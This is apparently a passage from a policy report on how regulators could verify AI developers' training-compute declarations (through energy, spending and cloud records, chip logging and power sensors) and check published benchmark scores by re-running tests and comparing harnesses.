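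Erben and colleagues suggest estimating training compute from the energy figures that developers must document under the AI Act. The regulator would infer chip-hours from the energy, then FLOP from the chip-hours, which requires knowing which chips the developer used. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the energy efficiency of leading AI clusters improved 1.34-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Over six years that is almost a sixfold gain, so the same amount of electricity could represent almost six times as many operations on the newest hardware as on hardware from 2019.

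The energy figure in a developer's documentation is also self-reported. A utility's meter is more independent, but it usually measures a whole site. Heim and colleagues mention EU rules that require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their installed power and energy use. A site just below that limit could run at most about 700 H100s and would need more than a year to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run. Any EU site that could finish one in a few months should therefore already be reporting. However, a site's annual total doesn't show how much of the energy went to a month-long training run and how much went to other work.

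Satellite images can reveal large data centres that nobody has reported. The buildings and the transmission lines that supply them are visible from above, and the buildings' waste heat shows up in infrared images. Where authorities publish planning and grid-connection applications, these can show, before a data centre opens, how much power its owner expects to need.

This works best for the largest sites. Pilz and colleagues estimated that Colossus, the largest cluster in their data in March 2025, needed about 300 MW. A 14 MW site is much less distinctive. Heim and Egan cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, only a minority of which contained AI chips. An image or a permit might show that a building has that much capacity, but not whether it is full of AI chips or what the chips are doing. Ansari notes that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training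 from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate.

Power records are better at ruling a run out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a proposal to check claims that chips are idle by measuring a data centre's power draw, accounting for any on-site generators. If a site full of H100s used only one gigawatt-hour in three months, nobody completed a 10^25 FLOP run there.

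### Spending

Compute is harder to estimate from spending than from electricity use. The same 7 million chip-hours cost $14 million at $2 an hour and $35 million at $5, while Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly $7 million for a run of this size. A payment of $14 million could therefore represent anything from 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues also estimate that the cost of an operation falls roughly 1.35-fold a year. The regulator should ask for invoices that state the chip type and hours as well as the amount due.

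Published financial accounts are even less useful, because they usually combine training with experiments and the cost of serving users. A developer that owns its chips pays for them once and spreads the cost over several years. Pilz and colleagues estimated the hardware cost of Colossus at $7 billion, and $14 million is 0.2% of that. They think their cost estimates are within a factor of three of the true value in 90% of cases, which is far too imprecise to reveal a single run.

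A published training cost may be an estimate rather than a record of payments. DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million for DeepSeek-V3. At $2 per GPU-hour, the model's 2.66 million GPU-hours of pre-training would cost $5.3 million, so the reported figure looks like an estimate based on rental prices. A cost calculated from GPU-hours cannot be used to confirm them.

### Why these records mostly give an upper bound

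Chip-hours, deliveries and electricity measure the total computing a company did or could have done. The same chips also serve users and run experiments, and some sit idle. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned clusters consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. A regulator that assumed a company had used its whole cluster to train one model could overestimate the run's compute tenfold.

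To turn the upper bound into an estimate, the developer has to explain where the rest of the compute went. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a form of compute accounting in which a company's declared workloads must add up to the known capacity of its chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) applies the idea to proving that a developer has not crossed a compute threshold. The developer would show that its workloads used all the available compute and that none of them contributed to a run above the threshold.

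An unreported training run is harder to detect in a larger cluster. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s supply 216 million chip-hours, enough for about 31 runs of 10^25 FLOP. If the developer accounts for 97% of those hours, the missing 3% is almost enough for another run of that size, but hardware failures and maintenance could easily explain a gap that small. With 10,000 chips over the same period, a run would use about a third of the chip-hours, and a gap that large would be hard to explain.

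The accounting therefore works best for medium-sized developers, which are also the most likely to be close to the EU threshold. At the largest companies, the uncertainty matters mainly for a smaller second model or a run they attribute to research.

### Finding runs that nobody declared

When a developer declares no training compute, the regulator has no figure to compare with an invoice. It has to start with everyone who has enough chips and find out how they used the chips.

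Cloud firms could help by identifying their largest customers, much as banks have to identify theirs. Heim and Egan propose that they record these customers' ultimate owners and key staff. Few customers would be involved. In late 2023, anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, so it would have been hard to rent 10,000 without attracting attention. But names, addresses and payment details are easy to fake, so Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the more thorough checks that banks use for high-risk clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the customer.

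The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required American cloud firms to identify foreign customers and report any that trained very large models. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still described regulating cloud access under US export rules as a future possibility. They propose auditing the computing capacity that cloud firms supply to each customer, and they rate such audits as moderately effective. Independent auditors accredited by the US government could do this work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

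The revoked order also required companies to report clusters with fast networking and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. At the H100's 16-bit speed, that is about 100,000 chips, enough to finish a 10^25 FLOP run in three days. A cluster a tenth of that size could finish the same run in a month, and companies would not have had to report it. The limit would have to be about 3 × 10^18 operations per second, roughly 30 times lower, to include every cluster that could reach the EU threshold within 90 days.

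Erben and colleagues suggest adding reports from chip vendors on large sales. These would help find owners who had not registered, although vendors may lose track of chips sold through resellers. For companies under persistent suspicion of fraud, they would also allow the use of satellite images and other intelligence, but only as a last resort because these methods are intrusive.

A developer could also divide a run among several cloud firms so that none sees the total. Heim and colleagues proposed that providers share information confidentially to detect this. They also expected such splitting to be impractical, because the US threshold of 10^26 was slightly above the largest models of the time, and the next generation would need about ten times as much compute. Splitting such a run into pieces below the threshold would take more than ten providers. This argument doesn't apply to the EU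 threshold, which many models exceed only slightly or moderately, so sharing information matters more there.

All of these methods produce a list of companies that could have trained a large model. The regulator still has to compare the list with the notifications it has received and question the companies that did not send one.

### Developers that own their data centres

A cloud firm's record is good evidence only if the firm has no reason to help the developer. Google builds data centres for its own AI products, and in 2024 OpenAI had close financial ties to Microsoft, as Anthropic did to Amazon. Heim and colleagues warned that year that cloud firms and developers with such ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress in AI.

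If the developer owns the data centre, the only outside sources left are the chip seller, the utility and the local authorities. Together they can confirm roughly how big the cluster is and how much electricity it used, but they can't see what it ran. Only the developer's own records can link a particular job to a particular model. The regulator can therefore independently estimate the most compute the cluster could have supplied, but must rely on the developer for how much of it went into a given model.

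Heim and colleagues suggest extra scrutiny for these companies, including direct inspections and whistleblower schemes. In the longer term, they propose that governments require more independence between large compute providers and their customers. Measurements taken on site or by the chips themselves could also provide the missing information, if regulators could trust the equipment.

### Data centres outside the EU

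Erben and colleagues put the share of data centres outside Europe at around 75%, but it is probably much higher for the clusters that matter here. In Pilz and colleagues' data for March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and the EU had about 5%. These shares are rough because the data cover only an estimated 10 to 20% of that performance, but the EU figure would have to be far too low to change the conclusion. Most of the cloud firms, utilities and chip sellers with useful records are beyond the Commission's direct reach.

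The United States has faced the same problem with data that American cloud firms stored abroad, and in 2018 it passed a law to help its investigators obtain such data. The EU could try to enforce its own rules outside its borders or make an agreement with the United States. Erben and colleagues also describe a voluntary arrangement in which developers ask their cloud firms for usage data and submit it as proof of compliance.

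The voluntary arrangement looks like the most practical of these for now, because the Commission can already demand information from a developer that sells in the EU, wherever its chips are. It would work even better if the cloud firm sent its statement straight to the regulator, so that the developer could not edit it. If a developer refused to authorise this, the Commission would have good reason to look more closely.

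### Estimating undisclosed models from outside

Researchers without legal powers also estimate training compute, but their success depends on what the developer has published. DeepSeek disclosed enough about its V3 model for outsiders to calculate its pre-training compute by two methods. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that among the developers that had released reasoning models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, only DeepSeek had given detailed information about its training methods or how it had divided its compute.

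If a developer discloses nothing about a model, researchers can start from the cluster that probably trained it. If the company is known to have 100,000 H100s, a low estimate would assume that it used a tenth of them for two months at 20% utilisation, for a total of 1 × 10^25 FLOP. A high estimate would assume that it used all of them for four months at 60% utilisation, for a total of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, sixty times as much. The model is therefore probably over the EU threshold, but it may or may not be over California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

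Often researchers don't know the cluster either. Pilz and colleagues' dataset included about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. It covered about half of Meta's AI supercomputer performance and none of Apple's. It also ends in March 2025, so it has no direct data on the clusters behind models from 2026. The performance of leading company clusters had been growing 2.7-fold a year, and if that continued, the largest would have become almost five times as powerful by October 2026. An estimate for a 2026 model that relied on the old data could be wrong by that factor, in addition to any error from guessing the length of the run.

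A developer could shrink the sixtyfold range to about threefold by publishing the number and type of chips it used and how long they ran, which would leave only utilisation unknown. This would reveal nothing about its model's design or data. An unaffiliated cloud firm could confirm these details from its invoices.

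## Measuring compute at the hardware

A developer that owns its data centre controls almost every record of what its chips did. To check the developer's compute figure independently, a regulator would have to take readings from the chips or from equipment attached to them. Some of the parts needed already exist, but the strongest schemes depend on methods researchers have not yet worked out.

### Chips that log their own work

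*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips record traces of their work and that inspectors check a sample of the chips. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) A large model has too many parameters to fit in one chip's memory, so developers split it across many chips. Each chip's piece of the model changes with every training step. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would briefly pause the work and save a copy of that piece to the developer's own storage. It would also record a hash of the copy, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the copy. The regulator would collect only the hash, which does not reveal the parameters.

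Inspectors would then visit a random sample of chips, or have them shipped to a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its security features, but expects most such attacks to leave visible damage.

The number of inspections depends on how many chips hold evidence. If a share q of a company's chips hold a snapshot from a particular run, the chance that n randomly chosen chips all miss it is (1 − q)^n. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need

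n ≥ ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

A developer hoping to avoid notice might spread a run of about 10^25 FLOP over a year, which would take only 314 H100s at peak speed, or 0.3% of the chips at a company with 100,000. Shavit assumes that each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average and that inspectors want a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. Under those assumptions, they would have to inspect 771 chips a year at that company, or seven a year at a company with 1,000 chips.

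An early snapshot proves little, because the developer could have stopped training soon afterwards. Shavit's figures therefore apply to runs of at least twice the size in question. To catch a run of exactly 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to look for any run that had passed half that amount. At the company with 100,000 chips, this would roughly double the number of inspections, to 1,500 a year.

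Short runs on large clusters, which are the hardest to find in electricity and sales records, are much easier to catch this way. If the same company used all 100,000 chips at once, the run would take about three days at 40% utilisation. About one chip in seven would log a snapshot during the second half of the run, so inspecting 16 chips would give a 90% chance of finding at least one that did.

Shavit also estimated the staff needed to detect training runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to sample about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed would rise with the number of chips and their speed.

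### Checking the training record

A snapshot proves that a piece of some model was on the chip, but not how the developer trained it. Shavit would therefore require developers to keep a training transcript containing the settings, the data in the order the model received it, and full copies of the parameters saved at intervals.

Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. Inspectors would instead pick a few pairs of neighbouring saved copies of the model, train from the earlier copy on the recorded data, and check whether the result is close to the later one. The match would not be exact, because small hardware effects make even identical runs diverge. The test would take place on a small cluster that both sides trust, cut off from outside networks, so that the regulator never sees the model or the data.

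A regulator could calculate a run's training compute from the parameter and token counts in a genuine transcript, without relying on the developer's summary. A developer could then no longer hide a run by understating both its tokens and its utilisation. Shavit would also require every run to start from random parameters produced by a known generator. This would expose a developer that reported the second half of a long run as a new, shorter one, or that left out a "failed" experiment whose parameters it had reused.

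The unsolved problem is telling a genuine transcript from a good forgery. Researchers have fooled earlier versions of the replay test, which others designed to prove who owns a model. Shavit's version has to withstand a developer that knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the original run. One remedy is to make developers commit to their settings and data by logging a hash of them before training starts. It is unclear how to do this for reinforcement learning, because much of the data is generated during the run.

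Sampling also requires a complete list of chips. Fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023, so Shavit proposes registering each chip when it leaves the factory and updating the register whenever it is resold. Inspectors would check the register by asking owners to produce their chips and explain where any missing ones went. But sellers had already delivered hundreds of thousands of chips by then, many without the security features the scheme needs. Some chips would also have to be exempt, since inspectors have no simple way to tell model training from other heavy computing. The scheme's guarantee covers neither the chips that lack these features nor the exempt ones.

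### Declared and undeclared uses

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from July 2025, divides verification into parts. For declared uses of compute, a verifier has to confirm that the work happened as described and that the result complies with the rules. It also has to rule out undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres. A developer intent on cheating would exploit whichever part the verifier checks least well. For example, perfect training transcripts are of little use if the developer has a second, unregistered cluster.

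The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all of these parts. Three are technical:

- **Security features inside the chips** would record or certify what the chips ran. Some chips already have such features, but the paper expects determined attackers to get around them. Repairing a flaw in the hardware could mean replacing the chip, and at $30,000 each, replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.
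- **Network taps** would record samples of the data passing between chips. The strongest versions require redesigned networking hardware.
- **Sensors** would measure power and other physical signals, for comparison with the work the developer declared. Engineers could add them to existing chips, but the analysis is unfinished and leaves room for small undeclared runs.

The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. They need little new technology and could start soonest. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a secret run on that scale could involve many people who might talk. How well these methods work would depend on how many people the developer needed and how loyal they were.

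Funding for the technical layers has been modest. Research on one family of tamper-resistant devices received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and most of the problems the paper lists had received little or no dedicated work as of early 2025.

### Accounting for chip time and power

Sensors that count active chip-hours would give compute accounting an independent total. To work out how much of that total the declared work explains, one method in the 2025 paper is to assume that the developer used its chips efficiently:

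Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

The developer in the earlier example trained a model with 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP at 60% utilisation but declared 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 20%. If the verifier assumed 50% utilisation, the declared work would account for only 40% of the chip-hours. An honest developer whose run really achieved 20% would get the same result, so the gap would justify an investigation but not a penalty.

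Power readings could help distinguish the two, because chips generally draw more power when they do more work. The calculation multiplies power by energy efficiency and adds up the result over time:

Operations = ∫ P(t) · E(t) dt

A chip's operations per second equal its power in watts multiplied by the number of operations it performs per joule. That number is difficult to determine because it changes with the number format, data movement to and from memory, and the chip's clock speed and temperature. The Commission also lets developers leave calculations repeated to save memory out of their compute totals, but power readings include the energy those calculations use.

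In 2026 a researcher tested power-based estimation on two Nvidia V100s, chips several generations old. The researcher wrote a program that imitates language-model training on randomly generated tokens and ran it in 88 configurations, varying model size, text length and other features. Software counted the operations in each run to give the true totals. The researcher calibrated the estimator on a random two-thirds of the configurations, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

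Using power alone, the estimator had a median error of 12.9%. Adding memory activity and traffic between the chips to the same kind of formula raised the error slightly, to 15.1%. A small neural network that used all these signals reduced it to 10.4%. On workloads designed to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low.

The typical error on ordinary workloads is well within the 30% margin that the Commission allows developers, but the worst error under pressure is far outside it. When an estimate is 41% too low, the true total is 69% higher than the estimate. A run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore be measured at 9.4 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold. Hardware measurement would still be an improvement on checking documents alone, which could let a developer hide a run almost three times the threshold.

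A regulator would also have to allow for honest error in both the developer's figure and the power estimate. If the true total was 30% above the developer's figure and the power estimate was 12.9% above the true total, the power estimate would be 47% above the developer's figure without anyone having cheated.

The experiment does not show that a regulator could get similar accuracy in a data centre. The researcher calibrated and tested the estimator on the same two chips, using the same kind of program. A regulator would need reference runs for each type of chip and number format, and the experiment used only a 16-bit format. The researcher also kept only configurations in which the chips were busy at least 80% of the time. In a real run, thousands of chips may wait for data, fail and restart, or switch between training and generating text.

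It also matters that the power figures came from sensors on the chips' own circuit boards, read through Nvidia's software, rather than from a meter for a whole building. Random errors would average out over more chips, but a wrong estimate of energy efficiency would push every chip's total in the same direction. The same person designed both the estimator and the workloads meant to defeat it, so an independent team might find larger errors.

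### What regulators could use now

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they were to being used. The table shows the ones that would help most in checking a compute figure.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Mechanism | What a regulator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud records | Chip-hours, for rented chips |
| Usable now | Site power metering | A rough limit on total computing |
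| Usable now | Data centre inspections | Which chips are on site |
| Needs engineering | Chip registry | How many chips each company owns |
| Needs engineering | Location checks through software | Whether chips are where their owners claim |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant operation counters | How many operations each chip performed |
| Needs research | Verified training transcripts | How the developer trained the model |
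| Needs research | Sealed processors that monitor each chip | Operations performed and data used |

The power estimator relies on site metering, which is established, but converting power readings into an operation count accurate enough for a legal threshold is still experimental.

Location checks need no new hardware on recent chips. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Location checks could help a regulator confirm that a developer's chips are at their declared site, and so identify which electricity meter to read, but they would not show what the chips computed.

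Reliable counters would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If work had begun in April 2026, the counters would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

Nvidia's existing H100 chips offer a weaker substitute, because their counters track operations and could supply the utilisation figure that invoices lack. Ansari considers these counters suitable for domestic regulation where compute providers cooperate, but the metering design most vulnerable to determined cheating, because Nvidia built them for debugging and they are accessible through the firmware. A cloud firm independent of the developer could read the counters and send the totals to the regulator. If the developer runs its own machines, the regulator would also need evidence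 that nobody had altered the firmware.

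## Re-running a published benchmark

A regulator that can send questions to a model can check a benchmark score by running the same test and seeing whether the result is similar. This requires no trusted hardware or access to the data centre. Outsiders have re-run tests made up of short questions and mostly confirmed the developers' figures. On long tasks that involve tools, an honest re-test can produce a very different score, because the result also depends on the software around the model.

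### How to run a re-test

The regulator first has to find out how the developer ran the test. The table lists what it should ask for.

| Setting | What the regulator should ask for |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact saved copy of the model, its number format, who hosted it and which safeguards were on |
| Task set | The version of the benchmark and a list of any missing tasks |
| Prompt | The full text, plus settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are |
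| Harness | The code, including how it handles long conversations |
| Tools | Everything the model could use, and whether it had internet access |
| Token budget | The limit for each task and the reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers) |
| Attempts | How many times the model tried each task, and whether the score is an average or a best result |
| Scoring rule | How the grader read and marked the answers, including any second model that did the marking |

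Most of these items appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside testers published by NAAIMES, an international network of nine countries and the EU. The guidance does not cover tests in which a model uses tools. For those, the regulator also needs the harness, the tools and the token budget, which Epoch AI publishes for its own coding tests.

Developers rarely publish enough detail for others to repeat a test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outside tester had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of these settings and the outside testers' records contained 16.6% of them. The records come from a shared database, so some settings may be missing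 only because contributors did not copy them over. A regulator with legal powers can ask the developer for the missing settings.

A model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, can depend on which problems are run. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the problems and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch uses 484 because the other 16 do not run reliably on its systems. A model that solved 358 of 477 problems would score 75%, but if it failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 71.6%. In another case, leaving out the 16 problems Epoch excludes would have changed GPT-5 Mini's score on one leaderboard by only 0.1 points.

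The number of attempts can matter far more. A model that solves a task 60% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent tries 99% of the time, and a developer could call either figure its success rate. Scoring rules can also push a score below chance. Epoch AI gives no marks for an answer in the wrong format, so Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on a test where guessing among the four options would have given it 25%.

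With the settings in hand, the regulator could work in this order:

1. Write down the settings and the planned comparison before seeing any results.
2. Run a few questions and read the transcripts, looking for refusals, cut-off answers and formatting errors.
3. Confirm that its copy of the model works properly by repeating a trusted score on some other benchmark.
4. Run the full test several times and keep every input, output and mark.
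5. Compare the average with the developer's figure, allowing for random error, and investigate any large gap question by question.

The third step needs care, because a regulator that keeps adjusting its set-up until it matches the developer's score will confirm whatever the developer claimed. But a badly configured copy of a model can do worse without any obvious sign of trouble, so NAAIMES advises testers to check early results against the developer's scores. When CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, to rule out errors in its own set-up. It then used that benchmark and eight others to assess the model. A regulator could calibrate its set-up in the same way, as long as it calibrates on a different score from the one it wants to check.

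### Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written by PhD-level experts. Epoch AI compared published scores with results from its own runs for eight models, the best-performing one it had tested from each developer. The scores below are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error | Gap in points | p-value |
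|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | 0.32 |

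The standard error measures how much Epoch's score would typically differ from the true value by chance. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the table. Statisticians usually call a gap significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and all eight p-values are well above that.

Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from an outside tester that the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six are higher than Epoch's, and the average gap across all seven is 1.1 points. Epoch's standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 1 point in that average, so the gap could be due to chance. If each reported score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch's, six or more of the seven would be above it about 6% of the time. Developers' scores could still have a slight upward bias, since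 a developer could try several prompts and publish the best result without inventing anything.

Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. That is fair for the leading models on GPQA Diamond, but a false claim would be easiest to expose on this benchmark, because the questions are public and any customer can run them. The comparison provides little evidence about tests that only the developer can run.

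After DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and also reproduced the developer's GPQA score (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

In an older exception, Anthropic claimed 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Chance would very rarely produce a gap of more than three standard errors. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings, but could not identify them because testers often do not report their prompt and temperature. The gap therefore does not establish that anyone misreported a score.

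Prompts seem to matter less on this benchmark now. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. Other tests are still sensitive to prompts. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without the answer format that Z.ai recommends.

### How large an overstatement would pass

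If each question is worth the same, the standard error of one run is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the model's true accuracy and n is the number of questions. With 198 questions and a true accuracy of 85%, the standard error is 2.5 points. A test at the usual 5% level flags only gaps larger than 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, so it will generally miss a smaller overstatement.

Larger overstatements would often pass too. A developer that claimed 90% for this model, whose true score is 85%, would pass about half the time, because the regulator's own run is as likely to land above 85% as below it. An overstatement would have to reach about 7 points for one run to catch it four times out of five. These figures treat the developer's score as exact. If the developer had run the test only once, its score would have random error too, and the smallest gap the regulator could flag would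 rise from 5 points to 7.

When the developer and the checker use the same questions, an unusually easy or hard set affects both scores equally. The only random error left comes from the model answering the same question differently on different runs, and averaging 16 runs cuts this error to a quarter of its single-run size. The table assumes that the true accuracy is 85% and that the developer's figure is exact.

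| Test | Questions | Standard error of one run | Smallest gap flagged with one run | Smallest gap flagged with 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short mathematics competition | 30 | 6.5 points | 12.8 points | 3.2 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.5 points | 5.0 points | 1.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.6 points | 3.1 points | 0.8 points |

These are the largest random errors possible at that accuracy. A model whose answers to most questions don't change between runs will vary less.

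Epoch usually runs GPQA Diamond 16 times, but its standard errors are still between two and three points. For the models it ran that often, most of this error must come from uncertainty about how they would do on other questions of the same kind. That uncertainty matters when judging a model's knowledge of science, but including it makes the standard error too large for checking a claim about these particular 198 questions. For example, the 2.8-point gap between Epoch's and Meta's scores for Llama 4 Maverick would be hard to attribute to chance if each had averaged 16 runs, but unremarkable if Meta ran the test once. The regulator therefore needs to know how many runs the developer's figure is based on.

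With the developer's logs, the regulator can compare results question by question instead of comparing only the two averages. Suppose a model fails 20 questions in all 16 of the regulator's runs, but the developer's log records correct answers to ten of them. Chance probably doesn't explain this, even if the overall scores differ by only a few points. A different prompt might, and the regulator could test this by running those ten questions with the developer's prompt.

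### Agentic tests and the harness

SWE-bench Verified is an agentic test, in which the model takes a series of actions such as reading files, running commands and editing code. Its 500 problems give it the smallest random error in the table above, but it is much harder to re-test than GPQA Diamond. Epoch found that changing only the harness moved scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both effects are several times the random error.

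Official testers face the same problem. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompt, harness and token budget. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded its harness, environments and token limits, and models' scores rose significantly. It re-tested the most important models and now shows only the new results by default. A regulator that compared a developer's 2026 score with one of Epoch's older runs might have found a gap caused by Epoch's older setup, not by the developer.

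Scores can even depend on which programming interface the tester uses to reach the model. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference between interfaces for its model on tau-bench, a test in which the model deals with a simulated user.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made up of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports scores from two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

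| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores are 62.7% and 99.9%, the best result under each harness. They come from different effort levels, but the gap is still at least 36 points when the effort level is the same. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work.

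OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that these features matter. It reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with the two features switched on. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, so the model repeatedly had to work out the rules again. OpenAI benefits from a harness that raises its scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's argument.

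ARC Prize still defends the Standard harness as a way to compare models on equal terms, while OpenAI prefers the settings that its customers use. They disagree about what the test should measure, so both of Astra's scores can be true. A regulator that got 62.7% in its own run would be wrong to accuse a developer of making up a reported score of 99.9%.

Quoting such a score without its harness can mislead people even if the number is correct. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was obtained with the Standard harness. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

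For an agentic test, the regulator should therefore run the model twice, once in the developer's harness to check the published score and once in a common harness to compare the model with others. SWE-bench already tests every model in the same minimal harness, separately from its open leaderboard. If the developer will not share its harness, the regulator should record the published score as unverified, whatever the run in the common harness shows.

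The regulator should also read the developer's harness before using it. Epoch warns that customising a harness for each model risks tuning the harness to the test. General features such as memory are fair if customers get them too, but hints written for particular tasks are not. Where a law or safety framework concerns what a model can do, the higher score is usually more relevant, provided the harness contains no such hints.

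### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can also mislead people by publishing only its best results, even if each one would survive a re-test. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in announcements of 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The tenth most common benchmark appeared in only about a quarter of the announcements.

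This makes it hard to compare models, but it does not show that developers hid bad results. Some benchmarks suit only certain products, and others were too new for earlier releases. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, the technical documents in which a developer may report results missing from its announcement. To find out whether a developer dropped a benchmark because of a poor score, the regulator would need a list of every evaluation the developer ran.

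The same applies to repeated runs of one test. Suppose a model's true accuracy on GPQA Diamond is 85%, and its developer runs the test five times and publishes the best score. With the one-run standard error of 2.5 points, the best of five would be about 3 points too high on average, and the best of 16 about 4.5 points too high. Either score would usually pass a single-run check. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because a model's answers to many questions do not change between runs.

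CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On the benchmarks CAISI chose, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. In CAISI's own runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

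CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not choose them to make DeepSeek look bad. But DeepSeek could not have published a PortBench score, because CAISI built that benchmark and keeps it private. The gap therefore does not prove DeepSeek suppressed poor results. DeepSeek may have trained its model in ways that help more on well-known public tests.

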